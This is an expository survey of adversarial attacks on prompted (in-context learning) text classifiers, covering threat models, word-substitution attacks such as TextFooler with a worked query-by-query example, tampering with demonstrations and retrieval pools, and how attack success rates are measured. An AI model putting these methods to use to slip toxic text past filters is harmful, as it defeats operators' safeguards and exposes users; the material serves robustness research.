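# Adversarial attacks on in-context learning: what white-box and gradient-free tests have shown

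## How a prompted classifier works and what an attacker may see and change

In-context learning (ICL) means getting a large language model to perform a task by putting a few worked examples into its prompt, the text that the model receives and continues. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, do not change. A common use is text classification, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, or posts into toxic and harmless. The operator writes a short instruction, adds some examples with their correct labels (demonstrations), appends the new text (the test input), and takes the model's continuation as the answer.

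The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the earliest known work on fooling automatic classifiers to 1988, and notes that by 2004 researchers had shown how to slip text past the linear models then used in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient method that also works on neural networks. Prompted classifiers are exposed to this kind of attack because strangers often write the text they sort. Their demonstrations add a newer vulnerability. These examples define the task and sit in the same prompt as the input, so someone who can alter them may change the classification without changing the input.

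### From prompt to label

Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, write the prompt as a chain of text pieces joined end to end:

P = I ⊕ π(x₁, y₁) ⊕ … ⊕ π(xₖ, yₖ) ⊕ π(x, ?)

I is the instruction, x₁ to xₖ are the texts of the k demonstrations, y₁ to yₖ are their labels, and x is the test input. The symbol π stands for a template, which lays out text and label in a fixed format, together with a "verbaliser", which turns a label number such as 0 into a word such as "negative". The question mark is the gap where the test input's own label would go. Given this prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the classifier returns the allowed label with the highest one:

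ŷ = argmax p(y | P; θ), over all labels y in the set Y

where θ stands for the model's weights.

For SST-2, a widely used set of sentences from film reviews, the template puts "Review:" before each text and "Sentiment:" before each label. A prompt with one demonstration might give the review "contains no wit, only labored gags" with the sentiment "negative", then the test input "the film is powerful, accessible and funny", and stop after the second "Sentiment:". Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.60 and "negative" 0.15, with the other 0.25 spread over words that are not labels. The classifier compares only the two label words and returns "positive". He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-Evader*, also rescale the label probabilities to sum to 1, which here gives 0.80 and 0.20 and does not change the result. To cause an error, an attacker has to make "negative" more probable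 than "positive", which can happen while the model still produces sensible output.

Small implementation choices affect what counts as an error. GPT-2's tokenizer, which cuts text into the units (tokens) that the model processes, splits "Negative" into "Neg" and "ative". In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore put a space before the word to get a single token whose probability they can compare. In the tests by He and colleagues, a prediction counts as wrong if none of the label names appears among the model's 50 most likely outputs. They describe such cases as rare, but under that rule an attack that only disrupts the model's answer format would also count as a success.

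The demonstrations usually come from a larger pool of labelled examples. In vanilla ICL, the operator picks them at random. Retrieval-based ICL picks the examples most similar to the test input, so each input gets its own prompt. kNN-ICL runs the stored examples through the model in advance and saves the probability distribution that each one produces. At prediction time, it finds the saved distributions closest to that of the test input and combines their labels with the model's own probabilities. Yu and colleagues give the neighbours' labels a weight of 0.2 and the model's probabilities a weight of 0.8.

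### Adversarial examples and the true label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong, although the correct answer has stayed the same. Changing "funny" to "tedious" to flip a sentiment classifier's output doesn't count, because the correct answer changes too. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, includes this condition in its notation by giving the original and altered texts the same true label. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which attacks language models prompted without any demonstrations, requires that the altered sentence keep its original meaning and that the model misclassify it.

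*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library for running such attacks, gives a standard example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, an earlier language model that developers train further for each task, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. After the attack program TextFooler replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier rated the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

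This condition is easy to meet with images, because an attacker can change an image too slightly for a human to notice. With text, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, a reader can always tell two different versions apart. Researchers therefore assume that a change to a text preserves the correct label if it preserves the meaning. This assumption can fail even in principle. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

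Alterations meant to preserve a text's meaning sometimes change it. TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a classifier that no longer labels that review positive is arguably not mistaken. In one study, people rated how well the alterations preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 5. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and a rival program 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. When the researchers tightened the similarity limits and added a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The classifiers in that study were small models of the time, not prompted ones. But Yu and colleagues still use TextFooler against prompted classifiers, so a high success rate from it probably includes some inputs whose true label changed.

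If the attacker alters only the demonstrations, this worry about the test input doesn't arise, but the demonstrations must still be fair examples of the task. Wang and colleagues require each altered demonstration to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its original, measured with a program that turns sentences into vectors. They apply the limit to every demonstration separately, because a single limit on a long prompt would let an attacker badly distort one part of it. Some attacks drop the requirement and swap the demonstrations' labels, which an operator could notice by rereading the prompt.

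### What the attacker knows, may change and wants

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what they can change and what they are trying to achieve. Two attacks on the same classifier can differ in all three, and their success rates then measure different things.

Knowledge comes down mostly to access to the model.

| Access | What the attacker has | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
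| White-box | The weights, and so the gradients | White-box |
| Score | The probability of each label, for every query | Black-box, score-based, soft-label |
| Label-only | The predicted label, for every query | Black-box, decision-based, hard-label |
| Zero-query | No response from the target model | Black-box, fully black-box |

As the right-hand column shows, "black-box" can refer to different levels of access. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a method for detecting attacks, assumes a black-box attacker who sees confidence scores with every prediction. *PivotAttack* (2026) allows its attacker only the label and calls that setting the most restrictive one, but the attacker in He and colleagues' work may not query the target at all while preparing an attack. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes black-box attacks that use confidence scores from those that use only the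 decision.

The term "white-box" is also used inconsistently. NIST uses it for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. He and colleagues apply it to the experiments of Yu and colleagues, who ran their attacks with the TextAttack library. For a classification task, TextAttack needs only an array of scores from the model. Wang and colleagues used the same library with the same kind of access but called their setting black-box.

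Strictly, white-box access means that the attacker holds the weights and can compute gradients from them. By that definition, both studies tested attackers with only score access, even though anyone could download the models. An attacker with the weights can also run a score-based search, so the worst case is at least as bad as these studies found. An attacker facing a commercial service could repeat the searches only if the service returns probabilities.

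What the attacker may change depends on who writes each part of the prompt. Anyone whose text the system sorts can change the test input, and a spammer, for example, controls only that part. The study by He and colleagues considers only changes to the test input. The operator normally writes the demonstrations, but outsiders can influence them if the operator copies a prompt from a public repository or uses examples that users have labelled. Wang and colleagues stress that demonstrations are attractive to an attacker because the operator may reuse them for many inputs, so a single change could cause errors on texts the attacker has never seen. Their basic search, however, works on one known test input at a time and uses its correct label as a guide. This assumes the attacker knows a lot, and they built a separate version to get around that limitation.

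An attacker may also change the stored pool from which the retriever selects examples for the prompt. Yu and colleagues contaminated this pool by replacing half of its examples with text from outside the task. Because the retriever chooses which examples reach the prompt, the effect depends on whether it selects the contaminated ones. Yu and colleagues also cite earlier work that altered the instruction, but they do not alter it in their own tests.

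Altering demonstrations or the pool resembles what NIST calls data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. But no training takes place here, so the damage lasts only as long as the altered examples stay in the prompt, and an operator who finds them can delete them.

NIST calls an attack untargeted if any wrong answer will do and targeted if the attacker wants one particular answer. With only two labels, the two aims are the same for a single input, because there is only one wrong answer, but they differ over a whole test set. An attacker who wants every review labeled "positive" doesn't need to change reviews that are already positive, and on a balanced set complete success would still leave accuracy at 50%. He and colleagues study this kind of one-way attack, in which toxic text has to pass as harmless and never the reverse.

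### Gradients, and why text cannot be nudged

Most methods for training neural networks, and the strongest methods for attacking them, rely on gradients. Start from the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient is a list of slopes: for each number that enters the calculation, it gives how fast the loss would rise if that number rose a little. Anyone who holds the weights can compute all the slopes together, at a cost comparable to running the model a few times. Training uses the slopes of the weights to push the loss down, and an attacker uses the slopes of the input to push it up. He and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a search for the altered input x′ that maximises

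L(M(x′), y) − λ · d(x, x′)

where L is the loss, M the model, y the true label, d a measure of how far x′ has moved from the original x, and λ the price that the attacker puts on moving. For a targeted attack the sign changes, and the attacker minimises the loss on the chosen label plus the price of moving.

An attacker can do this to an image almost mechanically. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 brightness values, and the gradient gives a slope for each one. The attacker makes each pixel slightly brighter where the slope is positive and slightly darker where it is negative. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the slopes average 0.1 in size, moving every pixel by 0.003 raises the loss by roughly 10,000 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 3, a large increase from a change nobody can see. The result is still a valid image, because a pixel can take nearly any brightness.

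A text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't change a word like "funny" by a small amount. The model does convert each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the loss has a slope with respect to those numbers. But a small step away from the embedding of "funny" leads to a point that belongs to no token, so the attacker can't enter it as text. The nearest real token may be too far away for the slope to predict the loss there, and it may mean something else. NIST names these two difficulties for attacks on text: the domain is discrete, and the altered text has to respect meaning. Gradient attacks on text therefore tend to use the slopes to shortlist promising substitutions and then run the model to find out which of them work. In the catalogue that Morris and colleagues compiled for *TextAttack*, HotFlip is the attack of this type.

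Attackers without gradients face the same problem with less information to guide their search. If each of 20 words can be kept or replaced with one of ten acceptable substitutes, the text has 11²⁰ possible versions, about 7 × 10²⁰, which is too many to try. *TextAttack* splits every attack on text into four parts: a goal that defines success, constraints that define a valid alteration, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method that picks among them.

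The most common search method in the catalogue first ranks the words by importance. An attacker with access to the scores can remove each word in turn, record how far the probability of the correct label falls, and then try replacements for the most important word before moving to the next. For the seven-word review above, the ranking takes seven queries. TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack all search this way and differ mainly in their replacements. TextFooler uses near-synonyms, TextBugger uses misspellings, and BERT-Attack uses words predicted by BERT. Searching this way takes extra computation, and Wang and colleagues list longer running time than gradient-based methods as a limitation of their own search.

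With label-only access, an attacker can't rank words by removing them one at a time, because removing one word usually doesn't change the label. According to *PivotAttack*, existing methods often begin with a heavily altered text, far from the original in meaning, and refine it step by step. *PivotAttack* instead starts from the original text and searches for the small group of words that keeps the prediction from changing. An attacker who can't query the target must rely on general knowledge of how such classifiers behave, or build the attack on another model and use it unchanged on the target. Researchers call it transfer when an attack built on one model also works on another.

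### What an attack success rate measures

Nearly every study reports an attack success rate (ASR), and the studies do not compute it in the same way. Yu and colleagues use the relative fall in accuracy:

ASR = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

Wang and colleagues report the share of initially correct classifications that become wrong after the attack. The study by He and colleagues considers only texts that a filter should catch. It measures recall, the share of those texts that the classifier catches, and defines ASR as the fall in recall in percentage points. It also reports a relative version, rASR, which divides that fall by the recall without the attack.

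Yu and colleagues prompted LLaMA-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, with eight randomly chosen demonstrations from SST-2, and it classified 92.66% of the test inputs correctly. After TextFooler altered the test inputs, accuracy fell to 52.18%. Dividing the 40.48-point fall by the original 92.66% gives an ASR of 43.69%. Under the definition of He and colleagues, the same fall in recall would be an ASR of 40.48 points and an rASR of 43.69%.

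The test set has 872 reviews, and the number the model classified correctly fell from about 808 to about 455. If none of the reviews it had got wrong became right, 353 of the 808 correct predictions flipped, and the measure used by Wang and colleagues is also 43.69%. If ten of the wrong predictions had become right by accident, 363 correct ones would have to have flipped to give the same accuracy, and the measure would be 44.9%.

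The relative fall in accuracy and the share of predictions flipped agree when the attacker leaves already-wrong predictions alone. For LLaMA-7B with eight SST-2 demonstrations, Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 92.2% to 40.2%, a relative fall of 56.40%, and that the attack success rate (ASR) was 56.42%. The two measures differ when an attacker reuses one ready-made alteration on many inputs, because some wrong predictions then become correct. For such attacks, Wang and colleagues use the relative fall. In one test it was −8.14%, meaning that the altered demonstrations improved the classifier's accuracy. The share of flipped predictions can never be negative, so it would not have shown this improvement.

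He et al. have a different reason for moving away from the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack flips. This measure ignores inputs the classifier already gets wrong, so if the classifier is poor, a high percentage may describe few texts. They measure the drop in percentage points instead, but this can understate an attack because the drop can't exceed the classifier's original score. A filter that catches 88.4% of toxic posts can lose at most 88.4 points, even if the attack always succeeds. They therefore also report the relative drop.

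None of these measures takes account of guessing. Someone who picks among L labels at random will be right 1/L of the time on average, so a classifier with clean accuracy A that has lost all its information has an ASR, in the relative sense, of 1 − 1/(L × A). On RTE, a two-label task in which the model judges whether one text supports a statement, the clean accuracy that Yu and colleagues report is 73.04%. A fall to 50% is already an ASR of 31.5%. Their other clean accuracies for the same model and random demonstrations give very different thresholds:

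| Task | Labels | Clean accuracy | ASR at which accuracy equals guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 2 | 92.66% | 46.0% |
| RTE (does one text support another) | 2 | 73.04% | 31.5% |
| MNLI (support, contradiction or neither) | 3 | 53.63% | 37.8% |
| TREC (type of question) | 6 | 76.07% | 78.1% |

An ASR of 43.69% on SST-2 leaves the classifier barely more accurate than random guessing, while the same ASR on TREC would leave it well above chance. Averaging ASR across tasks obscures this difference.

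Lost information alone does not push accuracy below the guessing level. For that, the altered text has to push each input towards its own wrong answer. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the accuracy of LLaMA-7B with eight RTE demonstrations fell from 61.8% to 0%. A search with many attempts can produce such a drop without complete control over the classifier's answers. If each harmless rewording has an even chance of flipping the answer, an attacker who tries twenty independent rewordings will fail on about one input in a million. A clean accuracy of 61.8% on a two-label task is consistent with a classifier that unsteady.

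Total success in one direction is even easier, because the attacker only has to push the classifier towards the same label for every input. A classifier that answers "harmless" to everything has a recall of zero on toxic text, and so an rASR of 100%.

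## How much predictions vary before anyone attacks, and on fixed sets of hard inputs

A prompted classifier can change its answer when the operator reorders the demonstrations, picks other correct ones or changes the punctuation between them. Attack results are hard to interpret without knowing how large these changes are. If reordering alone moves accuracy by six points, an attack that lowers it by six points shows little. Researchers have also tested prompted models on existing sets of difficult inputs. Neither kind of test involves an attacker who adapts to the model, so neither measures how far such an attacker could lower accuracy.

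### Order and choice of demonstrations

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, took two positive and two negative reviews from SST-2 and tried all 24 orders on several sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers found no pattern common to the good orders, which did not carry over between models. One order scored 88.7% on the GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and 51.6% on the version with 0.8 billion. Most of the bad orders made the model choose one label far too often. Correcting for that bias raised accuracy but left large differences between orders. On SST-2, accuracy varied less with order in larger models, but order still mattered when they classified sentences as subjective or objective.

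Newer models vary less on average. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on five classification tasks and two sets of mathematics problems, using ten sets of demonstrations, each in ten random orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points when only the order changed and 2.3 points when only the choice of demonstrations changed. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2 points puts the best and worst of ten orders about 6 points apart.

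These averages hide large differences between tasks (all figures are standard deviations in percentage points):

| Model | Order | Choice | Task most affected by order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2 | 1.6 | Newspaper topics, 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 3.9 | DBPedia, 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 2.9 | 2.8 | AG News, 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.6 | 2.6 | MMLU, 5.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.3 | 2.0 | DBPedia, 6.1 |

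DBPedia entries are sorted into 14 categories and AG News articles into four topics, while MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions. On DBPedia, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 32.6% accuracy over 128 orders of the prompt's examples and reached 64.3% with the best one. By Li and colleagues' own averages, three models are more order-sensitive than GPT-5-nano, although they describe it as the most sensitive model they tested. They did not test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model. An operator can avoid much of the accuracy loss from a bad order by trying a few dozen orders on about 250 labelled examples and keeping the best, although the best order for one dataset doesn't carry over to another.

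Accuracy also understates how often individual answers change, because corrected errors can offset new ones. Two orders that each get 80% of 500 two-label inputs right could disagree on as many as 200 of them. In *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) altered the prompt many times for each input and recorded how often the predicted label differed from the original one. They tested GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, two open models from 2021, on ten classification datasets.

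When Chen and colleagues replaced the instruction with another human-written one for the same task, the predicted label changed 43% of the time on GPT-J and 50% on GPT-Neo. Some of the replacements also shifted the meaning, for instance from whether a review is positive to whether its writer would recommend the product. They corrected these figures for the models' preference for particular labels. Without the correction, the measured sensitivity was about half as high, because a classifier that nearly always gives the same answer looks stable.

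### Format

Changes to a prompt that carry no meaning can still change a model's accuracy. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, Sclar and colleagues found that formatting changes moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B (2023) by up to 76 points. They also tried 320 formats on 53 tasks with GPT-3.5, and found a median difference between formats of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between demonstrations shifted accuracy by as much as 30 points. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still affected by it.

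Some of this variation may come from extracting the model's answer from its output rather than from the classification itself. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on questions without demonstrations, using five families of formats, and collected 140,000 answers. Much of the difference in accuracy between formats depended on whether a program could extract an answer from the output. A classifier that compares the probabilities of the allowed labels avoids this problem, so these results may overstate its sensitivity to format.

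### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

The studies of choice and order used ordinary demonstrations. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) deliberately used awkward but correctly labeled ones. They reversed the sentiment of SST-2 sentences, typically by adding a negation, and changed the labels to match. Each prompt held 32 demonstrations, and they averaged results over 100 random selections.

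Altering all 32 demonstrations lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B (2023) and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B (2024). Accuracy barely changed for the largest models in the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. Replacing demonstrations with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east" reduced accuracy only mildly, which suggests that the altered reviews misled the models in some specific way rather than only obscuring the task.

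The altered sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.919 to the originals, above the minimum of 0.8 that Wang and colleagues set for their attacks on demonstrations. The two groups may have measured similarity with different programs, though. Someone with no access to the older models could do them this much harm, but only by controlling most of the prompt. With half of the demonstrations altered at random, Llama-2-7B still scored 94.7%. With 28 of the 32 altered, it scored 72.9%, or 58.1% if the altered ones were closest to the test input. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, was more vulnerable to altered demonstrations at the start of the prompt.

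Robustness to awkward but correct demonstrations does not extend to false ones. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tests models on prompts whose rules and demonstrations conflict with reality. Excluding answers that matched neither reality nor the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) gave the real-world answer 55.08% of the time, and the other models did so between 13.56% and 44.78% of the time. Among Qwen3 base models, going from 0.6 to 14 billion weights raised ordinary in-context learning accuracy by 27.4 points but slightly lowered resistance to the misleading prompts. These results give some reason to doubt that larger models will ignore bad demonstrations in general, although the paper doesn't test altered classification inputs, and an operator may sometimes want a model to follow an invented rule.

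### Hard test inputs collected in advance

In fixed adversarial datasets, the test inputs themselves are hard. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models of that period on eight such datasets. Seven concern natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. HANS, for example, catches models that mistake shared wording for support. People wrote ANLI over three rounds to fool the models of the time. The other inference sets use negation, misspellings, or wording that misleads simple classifiers. The eighth set, PAWS, pairs questions that use nearly the same words in a different order, and the model must decide whether they mean the same thing.

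Each prompt contained eight demonstrations, and the researchers repeated every test four times with different ones. They compared ordinary prompts with prompts in which every demonstration also had a sentence explaining its label. In the explained version, the model had to write an explanation along with its own answer. The explanations that worked best came from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo), which had first seen a few written by people. Averaged over the eight sets, accuracy was as follows:

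| Model | Ordinary prompt | With ChatGPT's explanations | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.3% | 57.4% | 8.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8% | 66.3% | 6.5 |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.2% | 65.8% | 4.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.0% | 61.5% | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.4% | 70.4% | 10.0 |

The mean gain is 6.5 points, in line with the "over 6%" in the paper's abstract, but it varies widely between models. Explanations written by people did less well, lowering the average accuracy of three of the five models across all the tests, which included two ordinary datasets. When the researchers attached each explanation to the wrong demonstration, GPT-3.5-turbo did worse than with no explanations, so the content of the explanations mattered too.

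A higher score on hard inputs may only mean that the model is a better classifier in general. Zephyr's accuracy on SNLI, an ordinary inference dataset, was 9.9 points above its average on the adversarial inference sets. With explanations, both scores rose and the gap widened slightly to 10.5 points. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gap narrowed from 10.5 to 5.6 points, which is better evidence of added robustness.

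Choosing demonstrations by similarity to the test input, as retrieval-based ICL does, mostly helped on ordinary data. When the researchers used cosine similarity to retrieve demonstrations from ordinary training data, Zephyr's accuracy on SNLI rose from 67.1% to 77.0%, but its average on the adversarial inference sets fell from 57.2% to 55.6%. When they instead gave GPT-3.5-turbo demonstrations from ANLI's own training set, without explanations, its accuracy on the first round of ANLI rose from 52.6% to 62.4%. Some of the apparent weakness on that set therefore came from a mismatch between the demonstrations and the test. The same change made almost no difference on two other sets.

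A model can score below chance even on fixed inputs that nobody tailored to it. Mistral scored 23.0% on a three-label set built to contradict common surface patterns, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 42.9% on PAWS, which has two labels. Models that rely on the same misleading cue fail on the same texts, so someone who knows the cue can write inputs that cause these failures without querying the model.

### Altered questions put to Codex

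Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*, asked whether demonstrations could substitute for adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs. They used Codex (code-davinci-002), an OpenAI model for writing code, to turn questions into database queries, a harder task than choosing a label. They counted an answer as correct if running the query gave the right result.

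The researchers altered each test question in seven ways, from typing errors to complete paraphrases. For each kind of alteration, they generated 20 candidates, kept the ten closest in meaning to the original, and had human experts pick the best. They made these choices without using Codex's responses, so the test sets are fixed. Without demonstrations, Codex correctly answered 57.14% of the original questions in GeoQuery, a dataset about US geography. Typing errors reduced this to 53.85% and paraphrases to 31.87%.

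Adding ordinary demonstrations raised accuracy on both kinds of question:

| Demonstrations | Original questions | Altered questions (average) | Altered accuracy as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.14% | 41.44% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 66.48% | 53.38% | 80.3% |
| 20 | 79.67% | 60.43% | 75.9% |
| 50 | 84.62% | 66.58% | 78.7% |

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations make Codex more robust. They report that robust accuracy, the share of correctly answered questions that Codex still answers correctly after they are altered, rises from 75.67% with five demonstrations to 83.22% with fifty. But if Codex answered 84.62% of the original questions correctly and still got 83.22% of those right after alteration, it must have answered at least 70.4% of the altered questions correctly, and the paper reports 66.58%. These figures can't all be right if they refer to the same questions.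 The table supports the weaker conclusion that the first few demonstrations helped particularly on altered questions, and later ones raised accuracy on original and altered questions by similar proportions.

Adding altered questions to the prompt, the nearest equivalent of adversarial training, did little to improve robustness. With ten ordinary demonstrations, robust accuracy on GeoQuery was 77.28%. Adding altered demonstrations raised it to between 77.32% and 78.47%, depending on the kind of alteration, while adding ten more ordinary ones raised it to 78.74%. On Scholar, a second dataset, paraphrased demonstrations did slightly better than extra ordinary ones (56.58% against 55.97%), and the other kinds did worse. These differences are too small to show that altered demonstrations offer an advantage. The researchers also did not train Codex on altered questions, so they could not compare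 this method directly with adversarial training.

### Average variation and the worst case

All of these studies measure accuracy on alterations that someone chose without watching how the model responded to each input. An attacker looks for the alteration that works. If S(x) is the set of alterations that the attacker may make to input x, accuracy under the best possible attack on n inputs is

A = (1/n) · Σ min c(x′), with the minimum taken over all x′ in S(x)

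where c(x′) is 1 if the model classifies x′ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A fixed set contains one x′ for each input. If the attacker could have used that version too, the minimum can only be the same or lower. Accuracy on a fixed set is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under an attack fitted to the model. For sets such as HANS, which consist of new texts rather than altered versions of existing ones, even that limit holds only loosely.

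Average accuracy across alterations can be far above worst-case accuracy or equal to it. Suppose each of 20 permitted alterations has a 5% chance of changing a correct answer, so one chosen at random leaves 95% of the correct answers intact. If the 20 chances are independent, an attacker who tries all the alterations leaves only about 36% intact (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If every alteration instead changes the same 5% of answers, the attacker still leaves 95% intact. The average is 95% in both cases, so reporting it alone does not show how much damage an attacker could do.

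Research on prompt formats often reports the spread, which *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles* (2025) defines as the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. The spread is closer to a worst-case measure than a standard deviation is, but each accuracy is still measured with one format across the whole test set. Someone who could choose the worst format for each input would lower accuracy further. But an outsider can exploit this variation only by influencing the operator's part of the prompt.

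Predictions that change under harmless rewording may also be easy to attack. If a model gives two labels nearly equal probability, reordering the demonstrations may be enough to change its prediction, and so may substituting a synonym in the test input. Chen and colleagues found that sensitive predictions are more often wrong, with a correlation of about −0.4 between sensitivity and accuracy on GPT-J for all three kinds of prompt change. They therefore had the classifier abstain on sensitive inputs, which worked better than abstaining when its top label had a low probability.

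This correlation concerns errors that occur without an attacker, which an attack success rate based on flipped answers leaves out. For an attacker, it matters whether sensitive correct predictions flip more often, or after fewer queries, than other correct predictions. Chen, Lu, Li and their colleagues measured ordinary variation without attacking the same predictions, so their results can't show whether this happens. An experiment to test it would record how often each correct answer changes across orders and formats, then attack all the inputs with the same query limit. It would also have to correct for label bias, since a classifier that favours "harmless" may look stable on toxic posts while letting many of them through.

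## Existing word-substitution attacks on the test input

Measuring how far an adaptive attacker can lower accuracy requires a search against the model itself. Yu and colleagues ran such searches with TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, three programs written between 2018 and 2020 to attack earlier classifiers. The programs altered only the test input, and the main target was LLaMA-2-7B with eight demonstrations. Averaged over six tasks, the attack success rate against vanilla ICL was 53.56% for TextBugger, 55.65% for TextFooler and 67.74% for BERT-Attack.

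### How the programs search

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for an attacker with score access. The program ranks words by deletion, giving each word w in the text x an importance score:

I(w) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without w)

where y is the correct label. If removing w already changes the prediction to another label, the program adds the rise in that label's probability. With two labels whose probabilities sum to 1, this simply doubles the score.

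TextFooler then skips common words such as "the" and "when" and starts with the highest-scoring word that remains. It looks up the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms, and drops any with a cosine similarity below 0.7 or a different part of speech. It tries each remaining word in the text and uses a sentence encoder, a program that turns sentences into vectors, to discard versions whose meaning seems too different from the original. If any remaining versions change the prediction, TextFooler returns whichever of those the encoder rates closest to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word.

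In this invented example, the review is "a warm and clever film", the correct label is "positive", and only candidates that pass the filters count as queries.

| Step | Probability of "positive" | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the original | 0.90 | 1 |
| Remove each word in turn | without "a" 0.89, "warm" 0.78, "and" 0.89, "clever" 0.66, "film" 0.87 | 5 |
| Replace "clever" | "smart" 0.88, "ingenious" 0.86, "shrewd" 0.72, "crafty" 0.61 | 4 |
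| Replace "warm", with "crafty" in place | "heated" 0.53, "toasty" 0.46, "tepid" 0.22 | 3 |

After 13 queries, both "toasty" and "tepid" push the probability below 0.5. If the encoder rates "toasty" as closer to the original, the program returns "a toasty and crafty film", which is odd but still positive. If the encoder rates "tepid" as closer, the program returns a review that few readers would call positive, yet still counts it as a success.

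Attacking real texts takes many more queries. Against a BERT classifier, Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words. Against a prompted classifier, every query must also include the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues report that most of their attacks took 1 to 2.5 hours on one or two data-centre GPUs. That is practical for a researcher running the model locally, but someone attacking a commercial service would have to pay for the queries and might attract attention.

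*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack that first submits each sentence of a longer text separately to find those that most influence the result. The attack then ranks the words in those sentences by the effect of deleting each one, and tries five kinds of edit on each important word: inserting a space, dropping a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a lookalike (as in "fo0lish"), and replacing the word with a near neighbour in a vector space. It keeps the edit that most lowers the correct label's probability.

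The case for misspellings in 2018 was that classifiers had a fixed dictionary and treated every word outside it as the same "unknown" word, so a single typo could keep a classifier from recognizing "terrible" in a review. LLaMA-2 splits an unfamiliar word into smaller tokens it knows. A misspelling may still mislead it, but not for the original reason. Yu and colleagues describe TextBugger as typo-based, but the example they print replaces "used" with "utilize", so their TextBugger results cover more than typos.

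*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), a study of how to detect machine-written text, describes BERT-Attack as replacing words with others to which BERT assigns a high probability in the same position. An antonym often fits that position as well as a synonym does. "A warm and dull film", for example, is an ordinary phrase. This may partly explain BERT-Attack's higher success rate, and it is also a reason to check whether the original label is still correct after the substitution.

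### Accuracy under attack

The six tasks cover film reviews (SST-2 and MR), product reviews (CR), natural language inference (RTE and MNLI) and question types (TREC). The table gives vanilla ICL's accuracy, averaged over three random draws of demonstrations. The bottom row is the unweighted average of the six tasks.

| Task | No attack | TextBugger | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
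| SST-2 | 92.7% | 58.1% | 52.2% | 29.3% | 50% |
| MR | 92.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% | 30.1% | 50% |
| CR | 91.3% | 58.9% | 43.4% | 26.3% | 50% |
| RTE | 73.0% | 12.8% | 17.8% | 1.6% | 50% |
| MNLI | 53.6% | 16.9% | 22.6% | 31.7% | 33.3% |
| TREC | 76.1% | 29.6% | 32.3% | 29.9% | 16.7% |
| Average | 79.9% | 39.2% | 36.3% | 24.8% | 41.7% |

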